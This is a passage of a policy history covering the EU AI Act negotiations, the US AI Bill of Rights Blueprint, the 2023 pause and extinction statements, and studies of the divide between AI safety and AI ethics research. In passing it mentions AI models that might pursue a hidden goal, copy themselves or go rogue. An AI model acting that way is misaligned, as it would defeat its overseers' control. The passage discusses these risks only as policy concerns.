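In November 2021, 114 civil-society organisations published their fullest list of demands, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. They objected that the bill gave no rights to people assessed by AI systems. In the bill, "user" meant the employer or police force, not the job applicant or suspect. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly that the law should at minimum fully ban biometric identification in public and predictive policing, require impact assessments before systems are used, and provide redress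 for people harmed.

| Demand in November 2021 | Commission's bill, April 2021 | AI Act as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all remote biometric identification in public places | Ban on live police use, with exceptions | Similar ban, with exceptions; extra conditions for searches of recorded footage |
| Ban emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform people | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
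| Ban AI that predicts crime | Legal as a high-risk use | Ban on predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone |
| Fundamental-rights assessment before each high-risk use | None | Required of public bodies and some private ones |
| Right to an explanation | None | Yes, for many high-risk decisions |
| Right of affected people and campaign groups to complain | None | Yes |

The coalition won far more through amendments in Parliament than it had from the Commission. It failed mainly on police surveillance, where national governments wanted to keep their exceptions. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

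The 114 civil society organisations also called the European standards bodies "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors" and wanted legislators to make decisions about bias themselves. They thought the Commission's estimate of one to 25 supervisory staff per country was plainly too low. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by contrast, recorded complaints that the bill did too little to support innovation and new companies.

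The Future of Life Institute focused on a different gap in the bill, which classified systems by their intended purpose even though a language model such as GPT-3 had no single purpose. If a start-up built the CV-screening program on top of GPT-3, the start-up would have all the duties, although only OpenAI knew what was in the training data. In its 2021 response to the bill, the institute asked the EU to make developers of general-purpose systems assess the risks of all foreseeable uses. This argument did not depend on believing in extinction risk, so campaigners against present harms could support it too.

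A November 2021 draft from the Council, which represents national governments, largely exempted general-purpose systems unless someone sold them for a high-risk use. A year later the Council agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to these systems but left the details to a later decision. Negotiators rewrote these rules in 2023.

### The American Blueprint

In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced that it would draft a bill of rights for AI. Its leaders suggested that the government might refuse to buy software that violated these rights, or seek new laws. A year later, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) listed five protections. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should not misuse personal data. People should know when a system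 is judging them and why, and should be able to turn to a human instead.

Several people behind it came from the present-harms camp. Sorelle Friedler had co-chaired the 2018 fairness conference in New York. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who spent 15 months at the office, had helped organise the workshops that came before the conference. In 2015 the two and their colleagues had published a method for detecting breaches of the four-fifths rule in software.

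The Blueprint filled 73 pages because it added practical instructions to the principles. Venkatasubramanian said in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022) that it had taken time to make every part of the government comfortable with the text. Reaching that agreement meant giving up legal force. Under the White House's legal notice, *About This Document*, the Blueprint is non-binding, is not government policy and creates no right enforceable in court. The notice also allows for exceptions in law enforcement, which Venkatasubramanian described as a field with many known concerns and "very little governance".

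Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Hendrix that the document still mattered because the Trump administration had promoted AI without giving similar attention to civil liberties. The document seems to have had little direct influence. Only five of the 15 federal departments appear to have mentioned it by name in a public document, although 12 did some similar work.

Campaigners got more from existing laws. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) lists guidance on hiring software and disability from the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The guidance came out in May 2022, the same month the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant had discovered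 this by reapplying with a later date of birth. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. In June 2022 Meta agreed to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements, after the Justice Department accused it of breaking the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

These cases show that American agencies could win real changes without a new law, but much depended on luck, because few applicants would think to test an employer with a false birthday. Engler added that the EEOC could act against employers but not against software vendors such as HireVue, so it might have to pursue a faulty product one customer at a time. American courts have since begun to question that limit. In 2024 a federal judge let a discrimination suit against the software vendor Workday go ahead.

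### Why Europe legislated and Washington did not

The most important difference was who could start the process. The Commission could propose a regulation, and opponents in Parliament and the Council then mostly bargained over its contents. The Blueprint came from an office that could neither make rules nor introduce a bill. Any member of Congress can introduce one, but most bills never leave committee. Senator Ron Wyden and his allies proposed an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and again in 2022. It would have made companies assess the effects of automated decisions, but neither version reached a vote.

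The Commission also made a commercial argument for the bill. It based most of the text on the EU's power to protect the single market, and warned that member states were already considering their own rules. A company that sold across the EU might prefer one law to 27. In 2022 American companies faced few state laws on AI, so they had less reason to want a federal one.

Data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gave European campaigners legal terms that officials already used. In the United States, courts had recognised since 1971 that a hiring test could be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Agencies could therefore tell campaigners that the law already covered algorithms. This led to lawsuits sooner than in Europe but weakened the case for a new statute.

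The amount of lobbying explains less of the difference between Brussels and Washington. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2021 that the digital industry spent €97 million a year lobbying the EU. In Washington, Amazon and Meta each spent about $20 million that year. The industry spent heavily in both places, but its task was easier in Washington, where it only had to prevent a vote.

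Party control is not a sufficient explanation either. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022, though they were well short of 60 votes in the Senate. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2, with support from both parties, for a privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. The bill never reached the full House, largely because California Democrats, including the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, feared that it would override their state's stronger privacy law.

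The same demands did become binding in the United States where fewer people could block a bill. In 2021 New York's city council required employers that used automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. This was stricter in one respect than the Commission's bill, which let vendors assess their own tools. But the city let employers decide whether the law covered their tools, and after enforcement began in 2023, researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

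## The open letters of 2023 and the quarrel over distraction

The extinction-risk camp and the present-harms camp were on bad terms before most voters had heard of either. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just begun a year's work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant much the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). OpenAI released ChatGPT a couple of weeks later, and within six months two open letters had made the quarrel public.

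### Two statements in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, or risk losing control of civilisation, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". It also went well beyond a six-month pause. In a passage that Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces, the letter said that developers should build powerful systems only when they have good grounds to believe that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require stronger grounds. This is close to the precautionary camp's demand, although the letter did not say who would judge the evidence.

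The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. At first almost anyone could add a name, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the list included fake signatures in the names of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, before the institute began to verify them.

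Several prominent people did not sign the letter, for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought its demands were too weak, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Sam Altman complained that it lacked technical detail, and said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Geoffrey Hinton still worked at Google and did not want to criticise the company until he had left, which he did that May.

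The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence that AI with human-like abilities poses profound risks. But "Stochastic Parrots" had argued that systems with no understanding were already doing harm. Its authors replied on 31 March through Timnit Gebru's institute. DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and pointed out that the 2021 paper had already proposed them. But it said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, and it asked for rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

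Margaret Mitchell's criticism was more personal. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter's date. He stood to gain if his competitors paused, though this does not explain why Bengio signed. Mitchell also objected, correctly, that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Lawmakers later tried to solve that problem with compute thresholds.

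No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), his Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk and mentioned that the EU had since strengthened its draft law. The claim about the conversation is plausible, but the change to the EU draft is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because members of the European Parliament were already working on their amendments when the letter appeared.

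On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), the signatories included Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others. LeCun did not sign. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post about the announcement, welcomed the signatures of the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, and thought that such a simple sentence made it easier to assemble a broad coalition. The statement also contained no specific demands, so company heads who would never have agreed to a pause could sign it.

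The best-argued refusal, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), appeared the same day. It argued that if the signatories believed today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. It also argued that if the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could predict, more urgent harms should come first.

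This leaves out a common position in the extinction-risk camp, which is that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and that preparing for it may take longer than any warning would allow. Lazar and colleagues are more convincing about the dangers that people pose. They wrote that a malicious person could use a machine to do similar damage long before a machine could go rogue by itself. They also feared that the regulation the companies were proposing would entrench those companies' power.

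### Who gains from talk of extinction

Complaints about distraction predated the letters. In 2016 Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry. One said that Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's wonderful stories about superintelligence made it easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to talk about was not necessarily the greatest.

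After the letters, critics more often added that the distraction served the companies' interests. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the claim in a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, develops this into a history. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, did something new by advertising a catastrophe that had not happened, when even the nuclear industry had always played down the risk of accidents. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and talk of extinction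 made those problems look small while suggesting that only the companies could control their creations. That September Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

His evidence for a strategy is that the companies benefited and that the timing fits. He doubts that the executives agreed on it at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw that the story was working and used it. But some of the timing does not fit. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the text that negotiators agreed in December 2023 imposed more requirements on general-purpose models than the Commission's original bill had, and the Commission proposed its main delays only in November 2025. He also says that official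 documents before 2023 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The Obama White House's main report on AI in 2016 did mention that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct, but concluded that this possibility should have little influence on current policy.

The companies also took different positions. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative and futuristic predictions must not crowd out nearer problems. This was the distraction argument, and Meta had as much to lose from regulation as OpenAI. At a public debate in Toronto that June, LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and critic of extinction talk, debated Bengio and Tegmark. A company can use either extinction warnings or the distraction argument to resist a particular rule. OpenAI, whose chief executive had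 signed the extinction statement, was lobbying in Brussels at about the same time to keep its models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Kayser-Bril has good grounds for saying that executives who warned of catastrophe did not slow down, but this shows only that they gave up little by issuing the warnings, not whether the warnings were true.

Huw Price, a philosopher who founded the Cambridge risk centre with Jaan Tallinn, concentrates on that separate question. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people may safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because a missed one can kill. In 1986 engineers at Thiokol, a supplier for the space shuttle *Challenger*, warned that cold weather would make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them and approved the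 launch, and seven people died. Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction. He thinks *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss the danger with that much certainty.

Critics can object that by this rule any sufficiently frightening story would deserve attention. Price answers that experts' probabilities for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction, which is 500,000 times his limit. But these figures are not very reliable. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted answering such a survey because the questions never specified how the extinction would happen. Even so,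 a small fraction of 5% would be enough under Price's rule to justify taking the danger seriously. The rule is less useful for deciding how to divide money or time between this danger and certain harms such as wrongful arrests.

### Gebru and Torres on the camp's ideology

In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR also criticised the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, generally aligned with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Gebru and Émile Torres expanded this criticism in a 2024 paper, arguing that seven overlapping movements lie behind the race to build AGI. They named these the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They also linked the movements to eugenics.

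If they are right, the extinction-risk camp and the investors who want to go faster are branches of the same movement. Torres drew that conclusion in a podcast that Häggström summarises. Torres argued that even the people who want a slowdown cannot be trusted, because once they believe they have solved the technical problem they will rejoin the race to superintelligence, which Torres regards as an inherently Western and colonial project.

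Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the extinction-risk camp, concedes part of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of looking for discreditable origins for their opponents' ideas instead of answering their arguments, and of quoting unfairly. Hinton had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, although bias needed to be "confronted urgently", and Häggström says Gebru and Torres cut the part about bias.

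Torres's prediction can at least be checked against the camp's demands. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The condition alone is weak evidence of a shared ideology, though Torres could take the word "until" as confirmation. A regulator that approves a medicine once its maker has proved it safe does not become part of the drug industry by doing so.

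Häggström also offers an ideological explanation for the other side's view, suggesting that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculative, but it explains a belief by its holder's politics, which is what he objects to in Gebru and Torres. He gives his own side more useful advice about longtermist arguments, which he no longer likes to use in public because people who fear that AI may kill them and their families within years have no need to appeal to lives thousands of years in the future.

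He had also expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the present-harms camp. He takes this as a sign that the hostility is mostly one-sided. But the extinction-risk camp may have had less reason to complain, since in 2023 it had far richer donors and the attention of prime ministers.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

According to Häggström, if the attention and money available for AI's dangers are fixed, whatever goes to extinction risk is taken from present harms, but if the extinction warnings enlarge the total, both camps may gain. Suppose that work on present harms gets half of all the money, and that the warnings cut its share to 40%. It still gets more money than before if the total grows by more than a quarter. So extinction talk can take up a growing share of the debate, as critics complain, without anyone losing.

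He cites two early attempts to find out. Erich Grunewald compared measures of attention and resources before and after the spring of 2023 and found that work on present harms gained over the rest of the year. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have produced some of that gain anyway. Daniel Friedrich ran an experiment in which people became more supportive of work on present harms after reading about the extinction-risk camp's concerns.

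*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of the distraction argument. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. All participants then rated AI's dangers. If the distraction argument is right, those who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings.

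| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would the impact be? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
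| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjustment makes the test stricter, because someone who tests many hypotheses will find a few apparent effects by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first of them is statistically clear. The lack of distraction is informative because the headlines did change people's minds about extinction. On the five-point scale, they raised the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, both clearly more than chance.

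The one decrease, in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results. It had more participants, each of whom rated more statements, and the decrease did not recur. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. The experiment therefore rules out a large distraction effect from these headlines but not a very small one. No independent team appears to have repeated the study, although Friedrich's earlier experiment had pointed to the same conclusion.

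The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the result to mean that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following two years of news coverage.

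The study's main limit is that participants could raise their rating of one danger without lowering their rating of another, whereas foundations have limited budgets and parliamentary committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating machines as people, says that the study weighs against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracking hearings, grants and staff time over several years.

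The distraction argument fits poorly with what is known about funding. Open Philanthropy's founders came to AI from effective altruism, so if their grants displaced anything, it was probably charity for poor people or farm animals. The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to fund work on civil rights and technology. Extinction warnings are more likely to have diverted legislators' time, which is scarce, but they can also lead legislators to start learning about AI.

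Some campaigners who fear advanced AI now doubt that extinction holds enough of the public's attention to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction motivated them least, while those about jobs and the effects on children motivated them most. The team thinks people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. The finding is clearly useful to campaigners, and one test cannot settle the matter, but it agrees with the experiments in Zurich, where participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

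### Separate authors, overlapping problems

The best evidence that the camps are separate comes from lists of authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, starts with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". A language model then discarded papers about other subjects, which left 6,442. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by adding up the scores of their papers.

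They then linked any two authors who had written together and calculated homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same field. Homophily was 83.1%. It would have been about 51% if these researchers had picked their co-authors without regard to field, since the two groups are of similar size.

But the 83.1% seems to describe only the specialists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety specialists' links went to other safety specialists, and that the equivalent figure for ethics specialists was 68.2%. These figures match the 83.1% exactly if it excludes every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. About half of the researchers who publish regularly in these fields therefore use the vocabulary of both, which is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities.

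The paper's most striking claim needs more caution. The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains from a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most sciences a few people write with a great many others, so nearly all of this concentration would exist without any divide between the fields.

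The distance between the fields is also modest. A chain of at most five co-authorships links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But such a chain links only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists, so ethics researchers are about as far from one another as from safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also sorted papers by keyword, so some of the divide they measured is a difference in vocabulary. In a trial, the safety terms wrongly picked up 41% of unrelated papers and the ethics terms 56%, so they added the language model. It removed irrelevant papers, but the keywords still decided which field the others belonged to. The ethics list contains "transparency" and the safety list "AI transparency". A paper about stopping a chatbot from insulting people counts as ethics if it uses the term "hate speech" and as safety if it uses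 "guardrails". The language model's instructions gave a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, although harmful output is one of the present-harms camp's oldest concerns.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, avoided this problem by sorting papers by where they came from. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and institutes, and individual researchers. One of the two then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk, first from a list for its own field and then from both lists. They treated a label from the other field's list as a sign of overlap.

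Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that AI safety and AI ethics research share. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain a model's decisions, that benchmarks mislead, that developers reveal too little about their training data and that governments lack suitable rules. Their methods overlap less. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do, while only safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The language of safety papers has also become more like that of ethics papers over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. A single person did the labelling for the study, so someone else might have drawn the categories differently.

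The two studies are compatible because one measures who works together and the other what they work on. For example, a fairness researcher might want a model that ranks job applicants to give a rejected applicant a reason she can act on. A researcher at an AI laboratory might want to trace which parts of the same model produced the ranking, in case it is pursuing a hidden goal. Both need an explanation that matches what the model did, and each could use the other's methods. But people find co-authors in their own department, company or grant programme, so the two may never meet, even if neither has anything against the other. They may also disagree on the remedy, since the fairness researcher might want a right of appeal for the applicant and the laboratory researcher a limit on what the laboratory may train.

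Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the conflict. Under radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other, as in much of the argument about the TESCREAL bundle. Under disengagement, researchers say they would rather get on with technical work. Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides attend the same conference but speak on separate panels. Critical bridging, the approach they recommend, means working together on a shared problem, such as testing a model, while stating disagreements openly. They admit that confrontation is sometimes better, because a compromise can weaken a rule until it is useless. They also leave out funding and lobbying, which they think may be the main causes of the worst hostility.

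Both papers praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Stuart Russell's organisation, for bringing the fields together. Roytburg and Miller add that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so that the two fields coexist without being connected.

Neither study measures the precautionary camp. Each has two categories, and neither keyword list contains "precaution" or "burden of proof". The Zurich experiments also had no headline about licensing. A demand for proof before release can come from people who fear extinction or from people who fear a biased hiring tool, so counting those two groups separately does not detect it. Versions of that demand were nevertheless made in 2023. The pause letter said developers should have good grounds for confidence before they build, DAIR wanted companies to bear the burden of making their systems safe,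 and Lazar and colleagues said governments should "definitely" apply the precautionary principle.

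## Extinction risk enters legislation, 2023–2024

In the 18 months after the pause letter, officials in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento had to decide what to do about the most powerful AI models. The extinction-risk and present-harms camps both lobbied them, and asked for the same clauses more often than their quarrel over distraction would suggest. Drafters also had to define which models a clause covered, and three of the four resulting texts did so by the amount of computing used in training.

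### Measuring a model by its training

In *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, an April 2023 interview by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Max Tegmark explained the appeal of controlling computing power. He said that building a strong AI system takes data, skilled people and computing power. Data fits on a pocket-sized drive, and he considered it Orwellian to make every researcher register with the government. But training a model like GPT-4 might cost $100 million and needs a server farm whose heat is visible from space. He compared computing power to plutonium and uranium, which governments control because they are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain.

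A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Engineers therefore estimate the total, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

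The EU set its line at 10^25 FLOP. President Joe Biden's executive order and the Californian bill both used 10^26, ten times as much.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Invented model A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
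| Invented model B | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented model C | 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A company can make this calculation before training starts, so a legal duty can begin well before release. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with less than a tenth of the computing used for Llama, and reported that it did better than Llama on most standard tests. The formula also leaves out the computing a model uses while answering, and later "reasoning" models rely heavily on this. A threshold is therefore easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine than as proof that those models are dangerous.

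### The AI Act's last month of negotiation

OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels before ChatGPT existed. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a paper that the company had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued in it that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, though customers might put it to high-risk uses, and objected to an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. Parliament left that amendment out of the position it adopted in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of EDRi. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser duties on such models, so the paper shows what OpenAI wanted but does not prove that its request decided the outcome.

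Parliament did add separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung described a leaked draft that would require developers, with help from independent experts, to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

Both camps wanted duties of this kind. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and several colleagues published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, which 57 people and organisations signed, according to the Mozilla Foundation. In its proposals for the final talks, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted to stop companies from escaping their duties by declaring that nobody should use their model for high-risk purposes. It also asked for a new EU office to coordinate enforcement. Later that year the institute joined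 the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and a public-sector trade union in signing a letter published by the campaign group Avaaz. The signatories demanded fundamental-rights assessments for high-risk uses, which came from the present-harms camp, and rejected voluntary codes for general-purpose models, which suited both camps.

In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wrote that the danger comes from how people use AI and not from the technology, TechInformed reported. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The only firm duty was to publish model cards, the documents that Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had helped invent. Under this proposal, the law could cover the ChatGPT app but not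 GPT-4, the model inside it, according to Fortune (2023).

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) traced the three governments' position to two start-ups. France's Mistral AI had 22 employees, and its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation. Germany's Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times in six months and told them that the law should regulate uses of AI, not models. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. The national employers' associations of Germany and France also opposed the stricter rules, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

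Supporters of binding rules had less than a month to respond. Euronews (2023) reported that experts had signed an open letter to the three countries' leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputed the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, arguing that companies such as OpenAI sell access to the model itself. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* repeated the institute's 2021 argument that if developers had no duties, the burden would fall on small firms that build on their models.

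The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened them overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators agreed on the final version on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of this. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also:

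- notify the Commission;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may include a model that falls below the threshold. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A later code of practice specified the details.

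ControlAI listed the defeat of the exemption among its achievements. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the largest companies, because it dropped most of Parliament's binding duties, and quoted Mistral's head calling the law "perfectly manageable". The two groups were judging the deal against different starting points. The campaigners gained much compared with the three governments' paper, but they lost the duty to reduce risks that Parliament had backed in June for every model below the threshold.

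That loss has shrunk because companies have trained bigger models while the threshold has stayed the same. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above the threshold in early 2024, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk addresses concerns from each camp. It covers serious effects on public safety and on fundamental rights, and the explanatory text mentions both models that copy themselves and models that discriminate. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they doubt how enforceable and durable the rules will be. The rules do make that shift, but a developer still assesses its own model and does not need permission to release it.

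### Bletchley Park

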